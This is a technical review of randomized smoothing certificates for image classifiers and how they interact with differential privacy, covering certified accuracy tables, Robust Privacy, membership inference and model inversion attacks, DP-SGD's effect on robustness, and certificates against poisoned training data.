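Worst-case fine-tuning has the highest certified accuracy at every radius. At radius 0.5, its lead over the 2022 result is only three points on a sample of 100 images, well within the sampling error. At radius 1, the lead is about ten points, or roughly two standard errors, so it is probably real. At $\sigma = 1$, the single network has about the same certified accuracy as the 2022 denoiser, or slightly higher, and uses no extra data.

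Carlini and colleagues measured the effect of extra data on CIFAR-10 by comparing two classifiers, a vision transformer and a Wide-ResNet. The transformer was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 14 million photographs, some 280 times as many as the CIFAR-10 training set. The Wide-ResNet and the diffusion model were trained only on CIFAR-10. Without fine-tuning, the transformer certified 63.0% of images at radius 0.5 and the Wide-ResNet 55.7%. Fine-tuning on denoised images reduced the gap to less than two percentage points.

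| CIFAR-10 | $\sigma$ | Clean | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Data beyond CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denoiser, fine-tuned transformer (2022) | 0.25 | 91.2% | 79.3% | 65.5% | 0% | ImageNet-21k |
| Denoiser, fine-tuned Wide-ResNet (2022) | 0.25 | 85.9% | 76.7% | 63.8% | 0% | None |
| Single network for denoising and classifying (2025) | 0.25 | 83.6% | 73.4% | 61.4% | 0% | None |
| The same | 0.5 | 68.6% | 62.2% | 52.0% | 36.4% | None |
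| Denoiser with worst-case fine-tuning (2025) | 0.25 | 76.4% | 69.0% | 59.8% | 0% | None stated |
| The same | 0.5 | 75.2% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 46.6% | None stated |

The 2022 classifiers are still ahead at radii 0.25 and 0.5, with much higher clean accuracy. At radius 1, worst-case fine-tuning certifies 46.6% with 75.2% clean accuracy, compared with 36.4% and 74.5% for the 2022 Wide-ResNet at $\sigma = 0.5$. The Wide-ResNet may be ahead at small radii partly because Hedayatnia and colleagues used a weaker classifier, a ResNet-110.

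Results from 2026 don't clearly improve on earlier ones. The 2026 network with hybrid convolutions certifies 44.3% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.75, compared with 49.5% for the fine-tuned Wide-ResNet of 2022, at about the same reported clean accuracy. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on both datasets and nearly tenfold faster certification. It replaces the network with a linear approximation around each image and calculates how the noise spreads through it, so its radii depend on how accurate that approximation is.

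## Does the smoothing noise keep anything private?

Smoothing noise gives no differential privacy to a model's training records. DP-SGD does, but it certifies nothing about test images. Smoothing noise can hide some details of a user's input, but only if the prediction is certified and the details are smaller than the certified radius.

### Why neither noise does the other's job

To protect training records, the guarantee must hold for neighbouring training sets, meaning two sets that differ in one record. Suppose a hospital's network answers "pneumonia" for every X-ray if Mrs Smith's scan was in its training set, and "healthy" otherwise. Smoothing doesn't change these answers at any $\sigma$, because every noisy copy gets the same label. A single query reveals whether her scan was there, so the guarantee fails for every finite $\epsilon$. $\sigma$ is matched to how far an attacker can move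 an image, which is unrelated to how much one record can change the network.

Gaussian noise can help an attacker find out who was in the training set. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) altered each record with random noise, counted how often the model still gave the correct label, and guessed that the records with the most stable labels came from the training set. On data other than images, with 10,000 queries, this came within four percentage points of attacks that also see the model's confidence scores. The attacker's count is an estimate of $p_A$ for the correct class, which certificates also use. Only private training and a strong penalty on large weights reduced the leak meaningfully.

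Noise at prediction time can protect training records if its size matches the effect of one record on the prediction. *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction* (2020) describes a method that adds such noise to the class scores. Its guarantee covers a fixed number of test queries, and the noise has to grow in proportion to that number. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (2026) describes calculating the effect of one record as intractable for non-convex models, which include neural networks. It instead measures how stable the predictions are in practice and limits the information they carry. This method reached 87.79% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an information budget of $2^{-32}$ per query. The leakage adds up only linearly, so a million queries use about 0.0002.

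Conversely, DP-SGD does not certify predictions on images, because its neighbours are training sets, not images. A training method that returns the same network for every training set is perfectly private, with $\epsilon = 0$, but that network's prediction may change when one pixel changes by one step. So no value of $\epsilon$ implies a positive radius. Smoothing a privately trained network does give certificates, and Wu and colleagues point out that this uses no extra privacy budget.

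### From a certificate to a privacy guarantee

Jin and colleagues use a robustness certificate to prove a privacy property, the reverse of Lecuyer and colleagues, who used privacy to prove robustness. In Jin and colleagues' definition, an input $x$ has $(R,\alpha)$-Robust Privacy if, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, every input within distance $R$ of $x$ gets the same label.

The proof is a guessing game. An observer picks any input $x'$ within distance $R$ of $x$. A coin flip decides which of the two the model receives, and the observer sees the label and guesses which it was. If both inputs get the same label, the label carries no information and the guess is right half the time. The labels differ with probability at most $\alpha$, and in that case the observer might always be right. The chance of a correct guess is therefore at most

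$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\tfrac12+\alpha = \tfrac12+\tfrac{\alpha}{2}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$, the value that Jin and colleagues use, the bound is 50.5%. It holds whatever the observer knows about the two inputs.

The certified radius measures robustness and privacy, so more smoothing noise can increase both, whereas more noise in private training directly increases only privacy.

How much a given radius hides depends on the data. With a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, an observer can't tell which of many near-identical pictures the user sent, but still learns, for example, that it shows a cat. In a medical record with one sensitive number, the same guarantee can hide a range of ages or weights.

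The theorem concerns the exact majority vote, but a real system releases a vote over a limited number of draws. For an image with $p_A = 0.99$ and a radius certified from 100,000 draws, the top class may have only about 51% of the votes at the edge of that radius. If the system answers by a vote over 100 draws, it gives a different label there almost 40% of the time, and the observer can guess correctly about 70% of the time instead of 50.5%. The system can fix this by claiming only the smaller radius that guards against abstentions, within which the top class keeps 60% of the votes. With 1,000 draws, the chance of a different label is then below one in a billion.

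The privacy in Robust Privacy comes from the constant label, not from the randomness of the noise. Tian and Tandon (2024), in *Inference Privacy*, rely on the randomness instead. They add Gaussian noise to the input once and release the prediction, which makes every input $(\epsilon,\delta)$-indistinguishable from all others within a chosen radius. At $\epsilon = 1$, $\delta = 10^{-5}$ and a radius of 0.1, their formula gives $\sigma \approx 0.48$, and a fine-tuned ResNet-18 classified 67.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 93.3% under almost no noise. Smoothing takes a vote over many draws, which is more accurate but averages away the randomness that hid the input. An image with 55% of the votes has a certified radius of only $0.13\sigma$, so Robust Privacy gives it almost no protection, while a single noisy draw protects it as much as any other image.

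### Guessing a patient's age

Jin and colleagues tested the idea on 100,000 medical insurance records. A model based on decision trees predicted with 100% accuracy whether patients in the test records were high-risk. They scaled each feature by its standard deviation, smoothed the model, and certified each prediction with $\alpha = 0.01$.

The attacker knows everything about a patient except age and sees the label "high-risk". Starting from age 60, the attacker searches for the lowest age at which the model still gives that label. The attacker is left with the interval between that age and 60, and a longer interval means a less precise guess. Without smoothing, the median interval was 23.50 years.

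| $\sigma$ | Draws | Median interval | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 1,000 | 26.70 years | 91.15% |
| 0.6 | 5,000 | 27.73 years | 92.86% |
| 1.0 | 1,000 | 28.37 years | 81.95% |
| 1.0 | 5,000 | 29.96 years | 84.21% |

At $\sigma = 1$, the attacker can conclude that a typical patient is at least 30, instead of at least 36.5. That is a modest gain in privacy for a loss of 16 points of accuracy.

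The certified radius grew much more than the interval. With 5,000 draws, the median radius rose from 4.97 at $\sigma=0.1$ to 14.06 at $\sigma=1$. These figures must be in years, since 5,000 draws can't certify more than about $3.1\sigma$ in scaled units, and they are consistent with a standard deviation of 16 years for age. At $\sigma=0.1$, the certificate covers five years either side of the true age, but the median interval was 23.42 years, no longer than without smoothing. The certificate reflected uncertainty that the attacker already faced. Smoothing never changes a linear classifier's labels, so it hides nothing new from the attacker, however large the certified radius.

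Smoothing can lengthen the interval only by changing labels. If there are two labels and no abstentions, each age that moves into the "high-risk" range leaves the "not high-risk" range. If the cut-off falls from 36.5 to 30, an observer learns less about a patient labelled "high-risk" and more about one labelled "not high-risk". Jin and colleagues measured only the high-risk patients, so their result doesn't show that patients as a whole gain privacy.

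They also stress that more draws improved privacy and accuracy together. This is true of the system's output, but the exact majority vote doesn't depend on the number of draws. More draws bring the output closer to that vote, with a tighter bound on the radius and fewer abstentions (3.63% instead of 8.12% at $\sigma=1$). The improvement therefore has a limit, and the extra draws require five times as much computation per query.

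### Reconstructing a face

The other main experiment used a model inversion attack from *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion* (Kahla, Chen and colleagues, 2022). The attacker wants a picture of a person whom a face-recognition model was trained to recognise, and sees only the model's labels. The attacker trains an image generator on public photographs of other people and finds a generated face that gets the target's label. The attacker then tries 32 variations of that face, all at the same distance from it in the generator's latent code. If some get other labels, the attacker moves away from them, and if all get the target's label, the attacker increases the distance by 30%. The search takes 10,000 to 16,000 queries and ends deep inside the region that gets the target's label, where the face tends to be typical of that person.

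Jin and colleagues tried to reconstruct the faces of 100 of the 1,000 people their model could recognise, and used a separate network to judge whether each reconstruction showed the right person. The smoothed model always returned a label, so abstentions couldn't make the attack fail. They compared smoothing with 100 noise draws with DP-SGD and with randomised response, which replaces a share of the labels with random ones.

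| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 73% | 100% |
| Randomised response, 95% of labels kept | 71% | 95.4% |
| Smoothing, $\sigma=0.03$ | 44% | 100% |
| DP-SGD, $\rho=0.01$ | 44% | 97.3% |
| Smoothing, $\sigma=0.05$ | 21% | 98.4% |
| Smoothing, $\sigma=0.06$ | 17% | 95.0% |
| DP-SGD, more noise | 17% | 61.7% |
| Smoothing, $\sigma=0.08$ | 8% | 81.6% |

At $\sigma = 0.1$ attack success fell to 4%. Jin and colleagues compared smoothing's 98.4% accuracy with DP-SGD's 61.7%, but attack success was 21% for smoothing and 17% for DP-SGD. When attack success is 17% for both, smoothing's accuracy is 95.0%, still far above DP-SGD's. At $\sigma = 0.08$, using 100 draws instead of 10 raised accuracy from 78.3% to 81.6% and cut attack success from 12% to 8%, although that drop is four people out of 100, which is within the sampling error.

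The attack results are measurements, and no theorem guarantees them. The proof covers what one label reveals about one input, but this attacker combines thousands of labels for inputs they choose. Jin and colleagues also used the attack's recommended settings, which its designers tuned on unsmoothed models. An attacker who knows about the smoothing could start with larger steps or use more queries, so 4% may understate what a determined attacker can achieve.

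### Is DP-SGD the right comparison?

The comparison is fair for someone who wants to stop this particular attack, but it doesn't show that smoothing is the more private method. DP-SGD's guarantee hides whether any one photograph was in the training set. The attack instead recovers a person's typical face, which the model learns from all of that person's photographs, about 20 per person in this dataset. Even if nobody could tell whether any given photograph was used in training, the model could still reveal what the person looks like.

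The DP-SGD models in the test also had almost no formal privacy. Their $\epsilon$ ranged from 3.25 million to 115 million, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that such values have no quantitative meaning. The accuracy figures may favour smoothing too. A perfect score on 1,000 people suggests that the test photographs may have come from the training set, and if so, DP-SGD scores lower for memorising less.

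A fair test of whether training records are protected would use membership inference, which this experiment does not include. Jin and colleagues present the two defences as complementary and leave combining them to future work.

### Repeated queries and leaky radii

Under differential privacy, each release about the same input uses up some of the privacy budget. Tian and Tandon add the $\epsilon$ values, so 100 releases at $\epsilon = 0.1$ use a total of 10. A sharper theorem, which *Private Prediction via Shrinkage* (2026) restates, lowers the total to about 5.3 but slightly increases $\delta$.

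Robust Privacy gives a better guarantee under repetition. Jin and colleagues prove their bound for one release, but the argument extends easily to several. If several certified models each label the same input, all the labels stay constant within the smallest of the radii, except with probability at most the sum of the $\alpha$ values. For ten labels at $\alpha = 0.01$, the observer guesses correctly at most 55% of the time. Repeating a query to one model reveals nothing new if the model returns the exact majority vote. But with few noise draws, the answers near a boundary vary, and an observer can estimate the vote share from how often they change.

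The certified radius must stay secret because it can reveal the input. Suppose the system labels patients high-risk based only on whether they are older than 36.5. The radius is then approximately the distance to that cut-off, so an observer who sees "high-risk, radius 14 years" knows that the patient is about 50. At $\sigma = 1$ and 1,000 draws, an abstention would also reveal age more precisely than either label does, because the system would abstain mainly for patients within about a year and a half of the cut-off.

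Published radii would also expose training records. *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2020) found that training images generally had a larger average certified radius than other images, and that the gap grew as models overfitted more. Hiding the radius helps only partly, because an attacker who can see the predicted labels can add noise to a record and estimate how stable its label is.

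### Copying the model

Robust Privacy failed against model distillation, in which an attacker collects labels for many inputs and trains a copy of the model on them. Jin and colleagues smoothed a CIFAR-10 classifier with $\sigma$ from 0.01 to 0.10 and ran an attack that needs only labels. The copy became less accurate as $\sigma$ grew, but so did the original. Using 10 draws instead of 100 also tended to make both less accurate, whereas in the face experiment fewer draws had made the attack more successful.

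This is expected from a guarantee about small neighbourhoods. The guarantee hides where an input lies within a region that shares one label, but copying the model requires only the overall layout of those regions, which a useful service has to reveal through its labels. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the number of queries to counter this threat.

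## What does private training do to the certified radius?

Private training affects the certified radius only through the weights of the base classifier $f$, which determine $p_A$. In the best-known measurements, a CIFAR-10 network trained with DP-SGD has almost no certified accuracy, mostly because it was not trained on noisy images. Non-private networks trained without noisy images have the same problem.

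### From one training step to the radius

In each step, DP-SGD takes a random batch of about $B$ examples and clips each example's gradient to length at most $C$. Suppose $C=1$, and an easy image has a gradient of length 0.5 while a hard one has a gradient of length 20. Clipping reduces the hard image's influence on the weights from 40 times the easy image's to twice, so the network learns unusual images more slowly.

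DP-SGD then adds the training noise to the summed gradients and divides by $B$. The average of the clipped gradients has length at most $C$, while the noise in a network with $P$ weights is typically about $\rho C\sqrt P/B$ long. For $\rho=1.3$, $B=256$ and 400,000 weights, the noise is more than three times as long as the longest possible average gradient. Training still works because the noise points in a new random direction at every step and largely cancels out, while the gradients keep pointing roughly the same way.

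Some noise from private training stays in the final weights, and it can shrink the radius without changing a label. For example, a linear classifier with two classes and 3,072 inputs might have an image at distance 1 from the ideal boundary, straight out from it. Adding noise to every weight, with a standard deviation of 5% of the weight vector's length, almost certainly leaves the label unchanged. But it tilts the boundary, which reduces both the image's distance from it and the certified radius to about 0.34. With $\sigma=0.25$, $p_A$ falls from 0.99997 to 0.91. Noise of 1% would leave a radius of about 0.87. Real images also vary in directions unrelated to their class, so in practice the tilt flips some labels too.

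The theorem holds for any base classifier, so a certificate for a privately trained network is just as valid, though its radius may be small.

Smoothing a privately trained network uses no extra privacy budget, however many predictions the network makes. It needs only the trained weights and a test image, so the post-processing property applies. Published radii can expose training records when training is not private, but here the same $\epsilon$ covers them. Choosing $\sigma$ or the learning rate by comparing several runs on the private records does use extra budget, because each run uses the data again.

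### Averaging over noisy copies

A base classifier for smoothing needs training on noisy images, which is harder to do privately if each image enters the batch with extra noisy copies. If there are two such copies and DP-SGD treats all three images as separate examples, one record can change the sum of the gradients by $3C$ instead of $C$. DP-SGD must then add three times as much noise to that sum for the same $\epsilon$.

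Wu and colleagues solve this in their method, DP-CERT, by averaging the gradients of all versions of an image before clipping. If $x_i^0$ is the original image and $x_i^1,\dots,x_i^K$ are its copies, the update with learning rate $\eta$ is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\left[\frac1B\sum_i \mathrm{clip}_C\left(\frac1{K+1}\sum_{j=0}^{K}\nabla_\theta L(\theta;x_i^j,y_i)\right)+\frac{\rho C}{B}\,\xi\right],\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

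The record contributes only one clipped vector, so its influence on the sum is still at most $C$, regardless of how many copies are made or how they are made. The standard privacy accounting for DP-SGD therefore applies unchanged. Training takes more computation, because each image now needs $K+1$ gradients. Wu and colleagues claim no extra privacy from the noise on the images. The average also includes the original image's gradient, and counting the noise would require limiting the size of the images.

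They test four variants. DP-Gaussian uses copies with Gaussian noise of the same $\sigma$ as at prediction. DP-SmoothAdv instead uses copies from SmoothAdv, the adversarial search for nearby images that fool the smoothed classifier. DP-MACER uses noisy copies and adds MACER's penalty for small radii to the loss. DP-Stability also uses noisy copies, and penalises any difference between the class probabilities $F$ for the original and for each copy:

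$$\gamma\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(F(x_i)\,\|\,F(x_i^j)\big),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Earlier methods for combining the two guarantees needed extra network components or departed from standard DP-SGD, while DP-CERT fits into existing software for it.

### What the DP-CERT results compare

All the private networks in the experiments have $\epsilon=3$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small clothing images, Wu and colleagues trained a four-layer network from scratch with $K=2$. For CIFAR-10, they fine-tuned CrossViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, with $K=1$. They certified with 10,000 draws at $\sigma$ of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0.

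The table gives the ACR and the certified accuracy, in per cent, at radius 0.25. "Plain" means ordinary non-private training, and "noisy copies" means DP-Gaussian. Neither the plain network nor the DP-SGD network was trained on noisy images.

| Dataset | $\sigma$ | Certified: plain | DP-SGD | Noisy copies | ACR: plain | DP-SGD | Noisy copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.25 | 83.6 | 88.3 | 95.7 | 0.581 | 0.606 | 0.735 |
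| MNIST | 0.5 | 31.8 | 50.0 | 94.7 | 0.308 | 0.344 | 1.246 |
| MNIST | 1.0 | 10.7 | 10.4 | 85.6 | 0.257 | 0.260 | 1.262 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 55.5 | 53.2 | 75.8 | 0.359 | 0.343 | 0.545 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.5 | 34.9 | 29.8 | 73.0 | 0.331 | 0.309 | 0.879 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.0 | 21.2 | 13.5 | 65.4 | 0.342 | 0.338 | 1.101 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 9.5 | 3.3 | 41.8 | 0.055 | 0.023 | 0.246 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 9.7 | 9.8 | 35.5 | 0.092 | 0.057 | 0.288 |
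| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 9.7 | 5.9 | 25.4 | 0.079 | 0.029 | 0.299 |

Clean accuracy here is that of the base classifier, run once without noise.

| Dataset | Plain | DP-SGD | Noisy copies, $\sigma=0.25$ | $\sigma=0.5$ | $\sigma=1.0$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 99.1% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 97.7% | 96.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.3% | 85.9% | 84.8% | 82.4% | 81.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.8% | 89.7% | 87.6% | 87.5% | 88.6% |

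On CIFAR-10 at $\sigma=0.25$, adding one noisy copy per image to DP-SGD training raises certified accuracy from 3.3% to 41.8% and lowers clean accuracy from 89.74% to 87.61%. Both networks have the same $\epsilon$, so the comparison fairly measures what the copies contribute.

The plain network, trained without privacy, certifies only 9.5%, while a classifier that gives the same answer to every picture would certify 10%. Neither network can recognise noisy pictures, so the drop from 9.5% to 3.3% is weak evidence about the effect of privacy. On MNIST, the private network does better than the plain one at $\sigma=0.25$ and $\sigma=0.5$, in both certified accuracy and ACR. On Fashion-MNIST, it does worse at every noise level. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that DP-SGD doesn't always reduce certified robustness.

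The comparison lacks a non-private network trained on noisy copies. To isolate the effect of privacy, one would train the same pretrained network on the same noisy copies in three ways: without clipping or gradient noise, with clipping only, and with both. The drop from the first to the second would be due to clipping, and the drop from the second to the third would be due to gradient noise. Each version would need several runs with different random seeds and its own learning rate, since a rate that suits one can be poor for another.

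Results from other papers suggest that private training lowers certified accuracy substantially on CIFAR-10. The network that Cohen and colleagues trained from scratch on noisy images in 2019 certifies 61% at the same $\sigma$ and radius, and the fine-tuned transformer of Carlini and colleagues, which also removes noise from each copy first, certifies 79.3%. Neither was trained privately, but both also differ from CrossViT-Tiny in size and other aspects of training, so the gap between 41.8% and 61% can't be attributed to $\epsilon=3$ alone.

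At $\sigma=1$, the CIFAR-10 network trained with noisy copies has 88.6% clean accuracy and certifies 25.4% of images at radius 0.25. Most of that gap probably comes from smoothing itself, because the 88.6% is the network's accuracy on unaltered images, which training on the originals keeps high. The accuracy of the majority vote would be a better starting point, but the table doesn't include it. On MNIST at $\sigma=0.25$, no image can have a radius above 0.80 with 10,000 draws, so an ACR of 0.735 leaves little room for any method to do better.

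The four variants perform almost equally well. On CIFAR-10 at $\sigma=0.25$, certified accuracy is 44.3% for DP-SmoothAdv and between 41.6% and 41.8% for the others, while at $\sigma=1$ DP-SmoothAdv is the worst, at 21.0%. SmoothAdv and MACER clearly help non-private networks, but the CIFAR-10 test here probably understates the benefit of SmoothAdv. SmoothAdv's search is meant to attack an average over several noisy copies, and with $K=1$ it attacks only one. Wu and colleagues recommend plain Gaussian copies for training from scratch and DP-Stability for fine-tuning, where DP-Stability has the highest clean accuracy of the four.

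Even the averaging may matter less than the noise. On Fashion-MNIST at $\sigma=0.5$, certified accuracy hardly changed with the number of copies, even when one noisy copy replaced each original image, which requires no more gradients than ordinary DP-SGD.

### Does DP-SGD make networks more fragile?

Researchers have argued about this since 2020, mostly by attacking private networks without smoothing. In *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020) trained a small network on MNIST with $\rho=1.3$ and $C=1$, which gives $\epsilon$ below 5. Its clean accuracy was 96.5%, against 99.1% for ordinary training. They attacked both networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the image in many small steps, each in the direction that most increases the network's error. When PGD could change each pixel by up to 0.1, accuracy fell to 60.9% for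 the private network and 80.4% for the ordinary one. The private network's estimated average distance to the nearest boundary was also shorter, at 1.65 against 1.97.

They also tested 31 kinds of corruption, such as fog and blur, and these results matter more for smoothing. Extra brightness cut the private network's accuracy to 27.6%, while the ordinary network kept 96.7%. But under random speckle noise the private network was only 2.8 points behind, close to its 2.6-point gap on clean images. The radius depends on how a network handles random noise, so a network can be easier to attack and still lose little of its $p_A$. This may partly explain why DP-SGD does comparatively well on MNIST in the DP-CERT results.

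Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, varied $\rho$ and $C$ separately and added two attacks. One uses optimisation to look for the smallest change that fools the network. The other, the boundary attack, needs only the predicted labels. The results below are for one of their two MNIST networks.

| Training | l2 change needed to fool the network on every image | Boundary attack success within l2 distance 1 |
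| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 1.20 | 19.1% |
| Clipping only, $C=10$ | 1.38 | 17.0% |
| $\rho=1.3$, $C=1$ | 1.37 | 21.6% |
| $\rho=1.3$, $C=10$ | 0.45 | 86.9% |
| $\rho=2$, $C=10$ | 0.29 | 98.3% |

The two rows with $\rho=1.3$ have the same privacy guarantee, because $\epsilon$ depends on $\rho$, the batch size and the number of steps, but not on $C$. Yet one network is about as robust as the ordinary one, while the other is far more fragile. The noise has standard deviation $\rho C$, so raising $C$ from 1 to 10 makes it ten times larger but doesn't lengthen gradients that were already shorter than 1. On the other network, a version of LeNet, every private setting was more fragile than ordinary training, though with $C=1$ and $\rho=1.3$ the change needed fell only from 1.21 to 1.06.

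The network in the last row had looked fairly robust to PGD, whose success rate levelled off well below 100%. Boenisch and colleagues attribute this to gradient masking, which they suspect also explains earlier reports of robust private networks. Most of the network's gradients were exactly zero and the rest were huge, so they gave PGD no useful direction. The boundary attack, which doesn't use gradients, fooled the network on nearly every image.

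*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) reports that DP-SGD raised "MIA success rates" from 19% to 95%. MIA normally stands for membership inference attack, but these numbers match earlier results for the boundary attack on one of the networks with masked gradients, so they concern altered images, not the privacy of training records.

Bu and Zhang (2022), in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, disagreed with earlier work, arguing that it had used poor settings for the clipping length and learning rate, neither of which affects $\epsilon$. They took a network pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet images, trained only its last layer on CIFAR-10, and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD.

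| Training | Settings chosen for | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, changes up to 2/255 | Accuracy, changes up to 4/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $\epsilon=2$ | Clean accuracy | 92.9% | 33.2% | 0.2% |
| $\epsilon=2$ | Robustness | 89.7% | 81.1% | 68.9% |
| Not private | Clean accuracy | 94.6% | 59.6% | 16.0% |
| Not private | Robustness | 94.3% | 79.8% | 53.6% |

With the same privacy budget, accuracy under the smaller attack is either 33% or 81%, depending on settings that have nothing to do with privacy. In another experiment at $\epsilon=2$, raising the learning rate from $2^{-6}$ to $2^{-1}$ increased clean accuracy from 89.5% to 92.7% but cut accuracy under attack from 81.0% to 27.0%. Tuning a private network only for clean accuracy may therefore lead someone to choose a fragile one without noticing. Wu and colleagues report that their settings for DP-CERT gave the highest clean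 accuracy, and that choice may explain part of the weakness of their DP-SGD baseline.

Bu and Zhang explain how clipping could make a linear classifier more robust when it separates two clouds of points, one more spread out than the other. In ordinary training, points in the wider cloud have larger gradients and push the boundary to where clean accuracy is highest. A very small $C$ makes every point's gradient the same size, and the boundary can then settle where it best withstands an attack of some particular size. The analysis keeps the boundary's direction fixed and leaves out the training noise, so it does not cover the tilt caused by noisy weights.

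All the attacks in their tables follow gradients, so the results can't rule out the gradient masking that Boenisch and colleagues found. Training only the last layer is also a mild test. When they trained every layer of a ResNet-18 on face photographs, accuracy under changes of 2/255 was about 1% with and without private training.

In *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, Xu and Chen (2026) prove an upper limit on the loss under attack of a two-layer convolutional network. One term in that limit grows with the gradient noise and with the square root of the number of training steps. They conclude that the noise teaches the network features unrelated to the classes and makes its weights larger, which makes it easier to attack. This mechanism is plausible, but a rising upper limit doesn't prove that the loss itself rises. In their simulations, more noise raised the loss under attack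 only for certain classes and groups of images.

Their CIFAR-10 network at $\epsilon=3$ has 58% clean accuracy and 3% under changes of 4/255. The table has no non-private network for comparison, though, and Bu and Zhang cite an ordinary ImageNet network that falls from 76% to 0% under an attack of the same size. Xu and Chen also point to other work from 2026 suggesting the noise can improve accuracy on new data when the data have very many dimensions. The dispute was still open in July 2026, when *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cited both sides without choosing between them.

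Private training from scratch with common settings often gives a network that is easier to attack, and a large clipping length makes this much worse. The privacy guarantee doesn't make this inevitable, since equally private networks differ enormously in how easy they are to attack. Nobody in this dispute measured certified radii while varying $C$ and the learning rate, so how far the finding carries over to smoothing is unknown.

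### How steep is the network near an image?

The local Lipschitz constant is the fastest rate at which a network's output changes within some neighbourhood of an image. If it is small, noisy copies of the image give similar outputs, so the votes agree and the radius is large. Wu and colleagues estimated it for each test image by searching nearby images for the one that most changed the output of the network's second-to-last layer, relative to the largest change in any pixel. They also measured the gradient and curvature of the loss with respect to the pixels at the image itself.

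On MNIST at $\sigma=0.5$, images with larger certified radii had smaller values of all three measures. For the private networks, the local Lipschitz constant followed the radius most closely. Under DP-SGD, most images had small gradients, but a second group had very large ones. Wu and colleagues attribute this group to rare images, which clipping had kept from influencing the weights much. Training on noisy copies reduced the number of images with extreme values.

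These correlations hold across images for a single network but are less reliable across training methods. DP-Stability produced much lower local Lipschitz constants than the other three variants, but its ACR on MNIST at $\sigma=0.5$ was 1.248, almost the same as DP-Gaussian's 1.246. One likely reason is that noise of $\sigma=0.5$ moves an MNIST image by about 14 in l2 distance, and a measurement close to the image need not describe the network that far away.

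The standard certificate allows for the worst possible base classifier, so it doesn't use a Lipschitz constant. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) derives larger radii for base classifiers whose class probabilities can't change too fast, because such a classifier can't have the perfectly sharp boundary of the worst case. The gain in radius shrinks when $p_A$ or $\sigma$ is large. The published radii rely on estimates of the Lipschitz constant, so they are approximations and not guarantees.

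A provable Lipschitz constant would also help with privacy. *DP-SGD Without Clipping* (2023) builds networks with a known limit on how fast their outputs can change. The same limit bounds each example's gradient, so clipping is unnecessary, and it certifies robustness without sampling.

### When training noise does enter the formula

If the attacker can alter the training records as well as the test image, the certificate also depends on the gradient noise. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* treats training and prediction as a single random procedure. Each vote comes from a newly trained DP-SGD network applied to a new noisy copy of the image, so $p_A$ is the share of votes over the randomness in both the training and the image noise.

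The exact calculation is numerical, but when $\rho$ is large compared with the share $q$ of the records in each batch, a step of DP-SGD behaves almost like ordinary Gaussian noise. Suppose the attacker adds or removes $k$ training records. Over $T$ steps, this has a Gaussian differential privacy parameter of about $kq\sqrt T/\rho$, and a change of length $r$ to the image has the parameter $r/\sigma$. Since the squares add up, the label is safe as long as

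$$\sqrt{\left(\frac{k\,q\sqrt T}{\rho}\right)^2+\left(\frac r\sigma\right)^2}<\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

Training with $\rho=5$, $q=0.01$ and $T=800$ makes eight passes through the data. If $p_A=0.99$ and $\sigma=0.25$, the radius is 0.58 when the training data are intact and 0.51 when the attacker has changed 20 records. Doubling the training noise to $\rho=10$ raises the 0.51 to 0.56 if $p_A$ stays the same. If the image is unchanged, the certificate at $\rho=5$ covers up to 41 altered records.

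Training takes the most computation, because a thousand votes require a thousand trained networks, although the same networks can serve for every test image. Releasing a thousand networks trained on the same data also weakens the privacy of the training records. Their Gaussian privacy parameters combine as before, so the total is about 32 times that of a single network. If a system has to protect its training records as well as resist altered ones, its privacy budget must cover all thousand networks.

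## How do accuracy and radius change with the privacy budget?

A tighter privacy budget lowers clean accuracy, and it should lower certified accuracy faster. The evidence for the second claim is mostly arithmetic. Several papers train networks at a range of budgets, but they plot accuracy under particular attacks. They report certified accuracy in l2 distance at only two budgets, $\epsilon=1$ and $\epsilon=3$, and from different networks.

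The privacy budget affects accuracy and radius through the training noise $\rho$. Lowering $\epsilon$ from 8 to 3 takes about 2.3 times as much noise, and lowering it from 3 to 1 multiplies the noise by another 2.7. These figures use the Gaussian approximation of the previous section, with $\delta=10^{-5}$ and the same batch size and number of steps. The extra noise makes the base classifier worse, which lowers $p_A$.

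### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $p_A$ for a typical test image is 0.95 under a loose budget, 0.80 under a medium one and 0.60 under a tight one, with $\sigma=0.25$ throughout. The radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ falls from 0.41 to 0.21 to 0.06. The majority vote classifies the image correctly under all three budgets, so its clean accuracy doesn't change.

For a whole test set, we also need to know how much $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ for the correct class varies across images. Suppose it is normally distributed, with the typical image's value as its mean and a standard deviation of 1.

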